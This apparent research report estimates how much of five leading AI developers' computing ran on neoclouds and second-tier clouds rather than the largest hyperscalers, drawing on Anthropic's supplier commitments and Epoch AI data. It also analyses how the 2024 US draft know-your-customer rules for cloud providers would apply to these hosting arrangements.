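This arrangement transfers some of a cloud company's risks to Anthropic. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, while Broadcom's chip leases last five, so Anthropic will have to fill the same buildings with several generations of chips or pay for them to sit empty. Some sites will burn natural gas, and Anthropic must cover the uncapped fuel costs.

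Leasing chips also takes a great deal of spending out of the cloud category. Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, most of which probably goes to Broadcom, since the terms match. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments at $475 billion for cloud contracts alone and as much as $750 billion with chip leases, so a count of cloud contracts would miss more than a third of the higher figure. Fluidstack's role resembles Crusoe's at Abilene. Fluidstack may run the building, but Anthropic leases the chips, and it isn't clear that anyone sells Anthropic infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A rule that covers IaaS sellers might therefore not apply to anyone in this arrangement.

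With Anthropic Direct, Anthropic depends less on Google's cloud than on Google's technology, because the Broadcom leases appear to be largely for Google's TPUs. Anthropic has also agreed to buy TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, from Google among others, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic excludes this commitment from the $895.4 billion because the price and the amount delivered could still change.

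### The share outside the three largest clouds

Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 31%, and other suppliers for the remaining 69%. But about $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that can already be terminated, or that depend on a condition such as the supplier finding financing, a site or regulatory approval. Excluding these leaves $681.6 billion in firm commitments. If all the excluded arrangements are with other suppliers, the share outside the three clouds falls to 59%. It would be about 66% if Anthropic includes Microsoft's contract in the $213.8 billion because of its right to cancel undelivered parts.

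Both figures include Broadcom's chips, the leased buildings and the 20-year power agreements, so neither measures the neoclouds' share. A narrower count includes only the companies that sell computing to Anthropic under contracts of known value: the three clouds, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai.

This count needs a figure for the firm part of the SpaceX agreements. They don't seem to be in the $213.8 billion, because Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by September 2027, less than two months of SpaceX's full rent. Cape Fear Advisors attribute another $45.8 billion of the year's payments to long-term suppliers such as Google and Broadcom, so:

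$69.8 billion − $45.8 billion − $4.3 billion = $19.7 billion

If Anthropic gave SpaceX notice at the first opportunity, it would leave one agreement in early April and the other at the end of May. By then it would have paid roughly $20 billion since September. The match suggests that Anthropic's totals include only the part of the SpaceX agreements that it can't cancel.

| What the count includes | Total | Share outside Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
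|---|---|---|
| All commitments | $895.4 billion | 69% |
| All commitments except conditional or terminable ones | $681.6 billion | 59% |
| Seven sellers of computing, at full value | About $493 billion | 44% |
| The same seven, firm amounts only | About $313 billion | 12% |

The figure drops from 44% to 12% because nearly all the uncertainty is with the smaller suppliers. Google and Amazon can build from their own cash, so Anthropic had little reason to make their contracts depend on financing. Nscale and Lambda have to borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, and if they can't, the promise lapses. These two, the only neoclouds among the seven sellers, account for 17% of the full value but less than 2% of the firm amounts. Including CoreWeave would raise both percentages by an unknown amount.

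None of these shares measures Anthropic's current use. SpaceX has about 6% of the firm amounts in the narrow count, but it probably received half of Anthropic's computing budget in the third quarter of 2026. A ten-year contract with Amazon counts for much more in these shares than a few months' rent in Memphis, even while Anthropic is spending more on Memphis.

The totals in the press differ for similar reasons. Forlini gets $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the future TPU purchases to $417 billion of contracts, which she dates to 31 December 2025. If Global Data Center Hub's figures are right, that date is wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that day.

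### Which suppliers appear in whose filings

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners filed with the regulator in 2026. It found 18 relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both sides name each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic alone discloses eight, and the partner alone discloses four. In the remaining two, neither side names the other. One of these is with CoreWeave, which has mentioned Anthropic only in press releases and an investor presentation.

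Akamai is the most surprising omission from Anthropic's prospectus. It mainly speeds up the delivery of websites and video, but it also runs a general cloud, which makes it a second-tier cloud like Oracle, though far smaller. Its contract with Anthropic is worth about $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39% of Akamai's revenue but less than 5% of what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter rate. The contract therefore matters much more to Akamai's investors than to Anthropic's.

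Whether a supplier names Anthropic depends mostly on how large Anthropic's yearly commitment is relative to the supplier's revenue. The commitment is at least 39% of revenue at Akamai, Broadcom and SpaceX, and about 23 times revenue at Nscale, and all four name Anthropic. It is about 4% at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which refers only to "a private company", and about 2% at Microsoft, which doesn't name Anthropic either. Amazon is an exception because it names Anthropic even though the commitment is only 1.5% of its revenue.

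Contracts with small suppliers are therefore easier to find in the suppliers' own filings than contracts with large ones, so a count based only on these filings would overstate the neoclouds' role. The filings are still often the best evidence available, because most frontier developers have published nothing like Anthropic's prospectus. In Anthropic's case, they would have revealed eight of the 18 supplier relationships and missed its largest cloud contract.

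## Estimating the share across five leading developers

Nobody publishes the share of the leading developers' computing that runs outside the largest clouds. Anthropic's contracts help in estimating it, but they cover only what one developer has agreed to buy. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and how many each developer uses also help.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

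The method starts from chip makers' sales. In most quarters Nvidia says what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half, but it doesn't publish its sales to each hyperscaler. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and from Omdia. It then adjusts the shares until they fit both Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%.

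Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of sales and pay a discount d, their share of the chips exceeds their share of the revenue by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d at 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

The five companies own about 60% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Google and Amazon also keep the chips they design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million are TPUs.

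Oracle's part has to be worked out separately. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and almost three times as many in 2025 as in 2024. That suggests about 9.5 million in 2025 and 3.2 million in 2024. Oracle's share was about 5% in 2024, so:

7.5% × 9.5 million + 5% × 3.2 million ≈ 0.9 million

Oracle also owns some AMD chips, perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents. Including these, it had 4–5% of the world total. Without Oracle, the hyperscalers' share falls from 71% to about 66%.

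| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | 8.3 million | 41% |
| Oracle | 0.9 million | 4–5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 17% |

Oracle and CoreWeave thus owned about the same amount. Taking Oracle out of the five changes the ownership figures less than the usage figures, because OpenAI relies heavily on Oracle.

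The last row corresponds roughly to the "other" category in Epoch AI's data, for which no full breakdown exists. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of it. It also includes Tesla's 120,000 H100-equivalents for training its driving software, and chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments promote in their own countries, made up 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025. Many of those projects belong to neoclouds outside the US.

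Western neoclouds probably account for a modest part of this category. If CoreWeave is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, all 16 together owned at most about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8–9% of the world total.

The rise from 63% to 71% is less certain than the level. Epoch AI has tracked Google's TPUs only since 2023, so any older ones are missing from the data. They would have made up a larger part of the total in early 2024, when the world had far fewer chips, so the true rise was probably smaller. The share may also have started to fall by the end of 2025. In the quarter to January 2026, the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50%, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth.

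### How much the five developers use

Epoch AI estimates separately how much computing five developers use. Its figures for December 2025 include research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
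| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running worldwide and the five developers used 38% of them. If chips take two quarters, about 12 million were running and the five developers used 51%.

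The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because OpenAI has disclosed its total power. That power roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in December 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW in December 2025. To convert the last figure into computing capacity, Epoch AI first allows for rounding, for errors in OpenAI's number, and for a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole sites rather than IT power. These adjustments yield a median of 1,950 MW of IT power.

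Epoch AI then works out which chips that power runs. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, so its older chips stay in use while new ones arrive. Epoch AI therefore matches the power OpenAI added each year to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. To get the number of chips of each type, it divides the power assigned to that type by the power one chip needs, including the chip's share of the power for the server and other equipment.

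A simple check shows that the answer is reasonable. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 was 386,000 H100-equivalents, so for the capacity that OpenAI added in 2025:

(1,743,000 − 386,000) ÷ (1,900 − 600) MW ≈ 1,040 H100-equivalents per MW

Hoppers provide about 690 per MW and Blackwells about 1,210. One would expect a figure between the two in a year when Nvidia sold both, mostly Blackwells.

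Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending instead of its power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100-equivalents and power implies 384,000. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW covered whole sites, the company would have had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its spending.

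The other estimates use weaker evidence. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 GW, a figure from an OpenAI memo to investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, but known sites support a figure of this size. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had another 200,000.

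For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips. It estimates that 69% of Google's chips were installed and running and that DeepMind's work took 46% of those:

4.98 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.58 million

Google has said about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. That half includes outside customers and business use of DeepMind's Gemini models, so the figure only narrows the range for DeepMind's share. Epoch AI thinks that share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds of Google's total. The Meta estimate is also uncertain because Meta doesn't say how much of its computing goes to frontier AI rather than to recommending posts and advertisements.

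SpaceXAI is the easiest of the four. Its Colossus sites had 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds 61,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity. (A slightly different version of the estimate gives 635,000, which would hardly change the total.)

The most uncertain estimates are for developers that mainly use their parent companies' chips, which limits their effect on the estimated share outside the hyperscalers. An error of half a million in DeepMind's figure would change the total but not the amount of computing at Oracle or CoreWeave.

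### A low and a high estimate

The calculation below is original. It combines Epoch AI's estimates with CoreWeave's revenue shares, and neither company has published the result.

The low case includes only capacity that clearly went to a frontier developer: Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, and the CoreWeave capacity that OpenAI rented directly. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Its second-largest customer, almost certainly OpenAI, supplied 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that this customer rented about 156,000 H100-equivalents.

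The high case adds Meta's rented capacity and the 45% of CoreWeave that Microsoft rented, as if Microsoft had passed all of it on to OpenAI. It also raises the figure for Abilene from 250,000 to 510,000. Abilene didn't reach the higher figure until May 2026, but the estimates of the developers' total computing are for December 2025. The last column of the table corrects this mismatch.

| H100-equivalents | Low case | High case | High case with Abilene as of December 2025 |
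|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 250,000 | 510,000 | 250,000 |
| OpenAI's part of CoreWeave | 156,000 | 156,000 | 156,000 |
| Microsoft's part of CoreWeave | 0 | 351,000 | 351,000 |
| Meta's rented capacity | 0 | 91,000 | 91,000 |
| Total | 406,000 | 1,108,000 | 848,000 |
| Share of the five developers' 6.1 million | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Share of OpenAI's 1.74 million, without Meta's capacity | 23% | 58% | 43% |

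The best estimate is therefore that neoclouds and second-tier clouds supplied about 7% to 14% of the five developers' combined computing in December 2025, and 23% to 43% of OpenAI's. In the low case for the five developers, Oracle accounts for more than 60% of that share, while CoreWeave supplies only 2.5% of their total computing. Even in the corrected high case, the neoclouds' share is below 10%.

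The biggest assumption is how Microsoft uses the capacity it rents. If it keeps all of it for its own models and products, the share is close to the low case. Any chips that run OpenAI's models for Azure customers are probably outside OpenAI's 1.9 GW, so the high case could count them in CoreWeave's contribution but not in OpenAI's total.

CoreWeave's revenue shares are also from early 2026, and its customer mix was changing quickly. Epoch AI puts Microsoft at 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. That conflicts with the company's annual report, where about 67% is attributed to a limited number of customers, so the 72% may be for a single quarter. If Microsoft was still at 67% in December, the corrected high case rises to 17% for the five developers and 53% for OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's revenue was probably below 20%, which would offset some of the increase.

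The type of chip that OpenAI rented matters less, changing the low case by less than one percentage point. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, 20% of CoreWeave's revenue could pay for about 15% of its computing capacity if OpenAI rented only Hoppers, or about 25% if it rented only Blackwells.

Meta's figure of 91,000 is very uncertain and includes some capacity from Google, which is a hyperscaler. But the calculation leaves out the capacity that xAI rented, some of it probably from Oracle. Including all 61,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI allows for xAI's rentals and smaller sites would add one percentage point. The calculation also leaves out any capacity that OpenAI used at Oracle's other data centres, because there are no figures for it.

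The developers' total computing is also uncertain. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total was probably between 5 million and 7.5 million H100-equivalents, which would put the low case between 5% and 8% and the corrected high case between 11% and 17%. The uncertainty in OpenAI's computing has a larger effect on its own share. OpenAI's low case would be 19% if it had 2.19 million H100-equivalents and 32% if it had 1.25 million.

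### A check from individual sites

Epoch AI also lists large data centres with their owners and users, so an estimate can start with the capacity that was clearly not at Oracle or a neocloud.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used about 3.04 million H100-equivalents at their parent companies' own sites. Anthropic's 1.19 million came almost entirely from Amazon and Google. Three Microsoft sites that OpenAI used, near Atlanta and Phoenix and at a project called Osmium, had about 730,000. Together:

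3.04 million + 1.19 million + 0.73 million = 4.96 million

This leaves 1.17 million of the 6.1 million, or 19%, for everything else. Some of the remainder must be in older or smaller Microsoft data centres, because Epoch AI's list covers mostly large sites that opened in 2024 or later. The share at Oracle and the neoclouds was therefore probably well below 19%. But Microsoft also used two of the three sites for its own work, so OpenAI may have had less than 730,000 there, which would leave more for Oracle and the neoclouds.

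The same check on OpenAI alone leaves about 600,000 of its H100-equivalents without a known location, after counting the three Microsoft sites, Abilene and the CoreWeave capacity that OpenAI rents directly. These could include the 351,000 that Microsoft rented from CoreWeave, or they could all be in ordinary Microsoft data centres, and the site data aren't enough to tell which.

### How the share changed in 2026

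No one has published comparable estimates for all five developers in late 2026, so only the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic can be updated, and only roughly.

Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it added only Blackwells during the year, that would be 5.5 to 6.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI itself expects roughly fourfold growth, which implies about 7 million.

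The suppliers' side is better documented. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the completed Abilene campus at 1.02 million, though part of the last two buildings may not yet have been running in November. CoreWeave had about 1.7 to 1.9 million in September. Suppose OpenAI still rented 20% of CoreWeave and Microsoft 45%:

- Abilene and OpenAI's own part of CoreWeave would come to about 1.4 million, or 20–25% of OpenAI's computing.
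- Microsoft's part of CoreWeave would add about 0.8 million and bring the share to 31–40%.

These percentages are close to the 23–43% range for December 2025. Oracle and CoreWeave grew extremely fast, but OpenAI's total computing seems to have grown about as fast.

However, the forecasts for OpenAI may be too high. By mid-2026 the large Microsoft sites that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI, including a new campus in Wisconsin, were due to have about 1.55 million H100-equivalents. Adding the finished Abilene campus gives about 2.6 million. At the end of 2025 the named sites contained 56% of OpenAI's estimated computing capacity. If they contained the same proportion in late 2026, OpenAI had only about 4.6 million in total, and the range becomes 30–48%. A fair range for late 2026 is therefore 20% to nearly 50%. This excludes any capacity that Microsoft passed on from Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and IREN,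 or that OpenAI had at Oracle's other sites.

Anthropic's position changed much more. In December 2025 almost all of its computing came from Amazon and Google. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending about half of its computing budget on SpaceX. The original SpaceX package had 325,000 GPUs, including all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If the GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, the whole package was about 520,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's average monthly rent to SpaceX that quarter was about a third higher than the original $1.25 billion, which suggests about 700,000 H100-equivalents at the same price per unit.

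Anthropic started the year with 1.19 million, and Amazon added about 200,000 in Indiana by the summer, so suppliers other than SpaceX must have provided at least 1.4 million. SpaceX therefore supplied at most about a third of Anthropic's computing capacity but received half of its spending.

Neoclouds are only starting to matter for Anthropic. The Lake Mariner site in New York, where Fluidstack is involved, grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents at the end of October. Its chips are TPUs. If Anthropic leases them through Broadcom, as it does under Anthropic Direct, Fluidstack operates the site but does not sell the computing.

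Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s if they are Blackwells. DeepMind may use some of them, or Google may rent them out to its own cloud customers.

The hyperscalers have also been adding capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than CoreWeave's entire fleet. Some of these TPUs went to Anthropic, but Google is the main buyer, so DeepMind's computing capacity has probably grown quickly and kept down the neoclouds' share across the five developers.

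### Why this is not a share of training

These percentages describe computing capacity that developers can use for any purpose. Half of OpenAI's 2025 computing went to R&D. That half was equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s at the end of the year and cost about $8 billion over the year. The R&D share was higher in 2024.

This split leaves a very wide range for the share of OpenAI's R&D compute that came from Oracle and the neoclouds. In the low case, they supplied OpenAI with 406,000 H100-equivalents, and their share ranges from 0% if OpenAI used all of them to answer ChatGPT users to 47% if it used all of them for R&D. In the corrected high case, the range is 0% to 87%. The share must be above zero, because OpenAI said in July 2025 that it was already doing some training at Abilene, but the company has not published anything that would narrow the range much further.

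The other developers disclose even less. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, so its R&D compute was probably at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 1 million for R&D. It infers this partly from a $16.8 billion line in the 2025 accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mostly of shared AI research. But that amount also covers salaries and some costs unrelated to AI, so the inference is loose. There is no estimate of the split for Meta or SpaceXAI.

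Final training runs are an even smaller part, a pattern Epoch AI sees at OpenAI and other developers. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs, or about 13% of the computing that Epoch AI attributes to Meta's frontier AI work at the end of 2024.

A single host can therefore matter far more for a developer's final training run than for its computing as a whole. xAI trained Grok 2 on chips rented from Oracle, yet all of its rented capacity and smaller sites made up only about 17% of its computing by the end of 2024. Abilene had about 15% of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI did at least the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra there. Conversely, Anthropic rented a great deal of computing from SpaceX in 2026, but its first announced use for those chips was inference.

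Site size also limits which companies can host the largest runs. The biggest CoreWeave site on Epoch AI's list at the end of 2025, in Denton, Texas, had about 40,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 470,000 at Amazon's Indiana campus. Denton could have handled a run the size of Behemoth's, but not one like Astra's, which used chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s if they were GB200s. CoreWeave may have had larger sites that the list doesn't include. Denton was due to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026, so site size was less of an obstacle for CoreWeave by late 2026.

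However, a large site doesn't prove that a large training run took place there. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out that an operator can divide a data centre among several users and many jobs.

### The claim that neoclouds host 60% of training

*How Neoclouds Power the AI Boom*, an article from May 2026, gives a much higher figure. It claims that about 60% of "training-cluster-hours" at the top 20 AI labs in 2025 ran on neoclouds, 30% on hyperscalers and 10% on the labs' own infrastructure. The article ends with an advertisement for the domain name NeoClouds.com, so its publisher had a reason to make the industry look important.

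The publisher says only that it "tracked publicly disclosed compute deals". It doesn't list the 20 labs, define a neocloud, or explain how it got from deals to hours of training, which is the hardest step. Contracts normally give a price and a term, and sometimes a number of chips, but almost never the hours a customer will spend on training. A list of deals also misses computing that a company supplies to itself. Google doesn't need to sign a cloud contract for DeepMind to use its TPUs, which the article doesn't mention.

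Its list of the five biggest deals of 2025 also omits Microsoft's $17.4 billion contract with Nebius and Meta's contract with CoreWeave, worth up to $14.2 billion. The largest deals it lists are CoreWeave's with Microsoft, at $14 billion, and with OpenAI, at $11.9 billion. Fourth is a €1.1 billion contract between Nebius and the French developer Mistral. The article also counts OpenAI's "own builds" as infrastructure that a lab owns, although OpenAI owned very few of the chips it used.

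The 60% figure is incompatible with who owned the chips. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI ran about half of the five developers' computing on chips their own companies owned. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had rented everything from neoclouds, the neoclouds' share would have been 48%. In fact, those two developers got most of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

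CoreWeave's size supports the same conclusion. Its whole fleet equaled about 17% of the five developers' computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 13% at the end of 2025. These percentages include every chip CoreWeave rented to any customer for any purpose.

Neoclouds are unlikely to have supplied as much as 60% of training compute, even if they specialise in training and so have a larger share of it than of capacity. The R&D compute of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic alone came to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 60% of that is 1.5 million. CoreWeave and the next 15 Western neoclouds together owned at most about 1.7 million, including chips still waiting for power. A 60% share would have required nearly all of those chips for the R&D of three developers, one of which had its own supply from Google, and left almost nothing for Microsoft's other uses, for Meta or for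 the thousands of smaller companies that rent from neoclouds.

The 60% figure could be true if an hour on a cluster of 500 chips counts as much as an hour on a cluster of 100,000. The result would then depend mainly on how many clusters each lab rents. Most of the top 20 labs are much smaller than OpenAI, and many of them may well rent from neoclouds. But a figure calculated this way would be very weak evidence of where developers train the most capable models.

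## The US draft rules on cloud customers and large computing clusters

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed two rules that would cover neoclouds and Oracle. The January draft would make IaaS providers identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one trains a large AI model. The September draft would make companies report very large computing clusters and training runs, whoever the customer is. Neither rule is in force, but their definitions are the best guide to which hosts a US know-your-customer rule would cover.

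### What the January 2024 draft would require

The January draft began as a measure against hackers. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains that foreign attackers rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. The Bureau later extended the measure to cover AI training.

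Every US provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then determine whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. Beneficial owners are individuals who own or control at least 25% of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the draft would not apply to that account. If any is foreign, the provider would have to verify who they are before opening the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or falls out of use.

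Foreign resellers, which rent American computing and sell it on, would need an equivalent programme. A US provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a breach would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The part of the draft rules aimed at AI would require a provider to report, within 15 days, a transaction that lets a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider would have to identify the customer, give the estimated number of operations in the run, its dates and the type of chip, and describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft. A US company would also have to report a deal in which it pays for a stake in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits, if it has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model.

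The draft gives no number for "large". Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

The duty applies only to transactions of which the provider has "knowledge", and a neocloud may not know what its tenant is computing. But the draft uses export law's broad definition of knowledge, which includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. Providers would also have to tell Commerce what tools they use to detect large training runs. A neocloud that rents 50,000 networked GPUs to a foreign AI developer could hardly claim that it didn't know about a large training run, though one that rents out 500 might be able to.

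A civil fine could reach twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion on a $1 billion contract, which is large enough to matter even to these companies.

### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

The draft is based on two executive orders, Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, according to the National Law Review. The duty to verify foreign customers and the power to restrict the accounts of particular foreign persons or countries come from the 2021 order. The training reports and the duties for foreign resellers come from the 2023 order.

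Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. His own 2021 order remains in force. It relies on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015, that lapses unless the president renews it each year. Trump renewed it in March 2026 (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, Federal Register, 2026).

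Commerce could therefore still finish the customer-identification half of the draft. It might also try to keep the training reports, since the draft's formal list of legal authorities includes the 2021 order and omits the 2023 one. That argument looks weak, because the 2021 order, as the Bureau describes it, covers identity, record-keeping and blocking abusers, but not AI training.

Commerce shows little sign of trying to finalize the draft. It classed the draft as a significant regulation, so a final version would normally need White House review. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's list of rules in that review, included neither of the 2024 drafts among its 187 entries in early December 2026. Commerce may have dropped them or only set them aside.

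### Which companies count as IaaS providers

The January draft defines a US IaaS provider as "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product". A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches) or anyone located in the United States.

This definition has no size threshold. Commerce considered excluding small companies but decided against it because an attacker could do serious damage from a small provider's servers. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, most of which probably sell no IaaS.

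The draft also covers dedicated physical machines, which it calls "bare-metal servers", whether the provider manages the system or only keeps it available. Many cloud customers rent a virtual machine, which is a slice of a computer shared with other customers. Neoclouds often rent out whole servers instead, so a definition limited to virtual machines would have missed much of their business.

CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe Cloud would be providers under this definition. Oracle would also be one, as would SpaceX when it rents out GPUs, because the definition depends on what a company offers rather than its main business. Akamai's older business of speeding up websites would count too, since the Bureau includes content delivery networks.

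The draft rules cover a service only if the customer can run software of its own choosing. They therefore cover renting the machines on which a developer trains a model, but leave out most of what the developer later sells. They generally would not cover access to a finished model, because someone who sends questions to a model over the internet can't choose what software runs.

### Five arrangements

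The definition reaches nearly every American neocloud, but what a neocloud would have to do depends on its customer.

| Arrangement | Who would have to identify whom |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave rents to OpenAI | CoreWeave establishes that OpenAI is American, and stops there |
| A foreign-based neocloud rents out machines at a US site | Its US subsidiary, if that is the seller, verifies foreign customers |
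| A neocloud rents to Microsoft, which supplies someone else | The neocloud establishes that Microsoft is American; Microsoft verifies its own foreign customers |
| Crusoe provides a building to Oracle | Crusoe identifies nobody; Oracle checks whoever rents the computers |
| Oracle rents to a foreign company | Oracle verifies the company and its beneficial owners |

CoreWeave would have to use reasonable care to confirm that OpenAI is American and to check for foreign beneficial owners, rather than rely on OpenAI's word. A foreign company's minority stake would not by itself give OpenAI a foreign beneficial owner, because only individuals count as beneficial owners. After this check, CoreWeave would have no duty to report anything OpenAI trained, however large.

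Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, supplies Microsoft from a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. Its machines there count as American IaaS because they operate on US territory, but the duties fall on US persons that sell the service. If a US subsidiary signed the contracts, it would clearly be a US person. If the Dutch parent signed them, its status would depend on whether having a data centre in New Jersey makes a company "located in the United States", which the draft doesn't explain. The parent might instead count as a foreign reseller of its subsidiary's machines, but the executive order behind the reseller duties has been revoked. In any of these cases, Nebius would have little to do for Microsoft, because Microsoft is American.

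The draft has a similar gap for American companies abroad, because the Bureau proposed not to count a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers. If CoreWeave's local subsidiaries sell its overseas capacity as their own, the draft may not apply to that capacity. It also wouldn't apply to a European company renting European machines to Mistral, the French developer.

A US company that resells IaaS is itself a provider under the draft. If Microsoft rented machines from a neocloud and then rented them to a foreign customer, it would have to verify that customer. If it rented them to OpenAI, it would only have to confirm that OpenAI is American. If it used them to run OpenAI's models for Azure customers, most of those customers would not be renting IaaS.

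It is less clear whether the neocloud would have to check Microsoft's own customers. The Bureau's explanation of the draft suggests the exemption for an American customer ends if that customer resells part of its account to a foreigner. The proposed legal text has no such condition. If the explanation is right, Nebius or IREN would need to know what Microsoft does with the machines, and Microsoft may not want to tell them.

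Crusoe supplied only a building at Abilene, not processing, storage or networking, so it would not count as a provider. It would become one if it rented out its own chips there. In a similar example from the Bureau, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers in a third company's facility, and only the company doing the training has to report. Anthropic Direct is harder to classify, but the classification would make no practical difference because Anthropic is American.

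**Oracle and a foreign company.** Only here would the whole draft apply. Oracle would verify the customer before opening the account, keep the records and report any large training run. This could be useful, because Oracle's AI customers include Chinese companies. (A separate export rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains.)

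The foreign company might avoid the check by renting through a subsidiary organised under US law, which would be a US person. Oracle would still have to look for foreign beneficial owners. But a large listed company may have no individual shareholder with 25%, and whether the subsidiary had a foreign beneficial owner would then depend on who exercises "substantial control". Commerce asked for comments on what that phrase should mean.

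### Why full coverage would still leave out the leading developers

The five leading developers, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, are all American. Neoclouds and Oracle supplied perhaps 7% to 14% of their computing in December 2025. Even if the share had been 60%, hosts complying with the January draft, had it been in force, would have confirmed that these tenants were American and done nothing further.

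This limits how much the neoclouds' share matters for the rule. It would be unfair to call it a drafting mistake, because the 2021 order is about foreign hackers and the draft does what the order requires.

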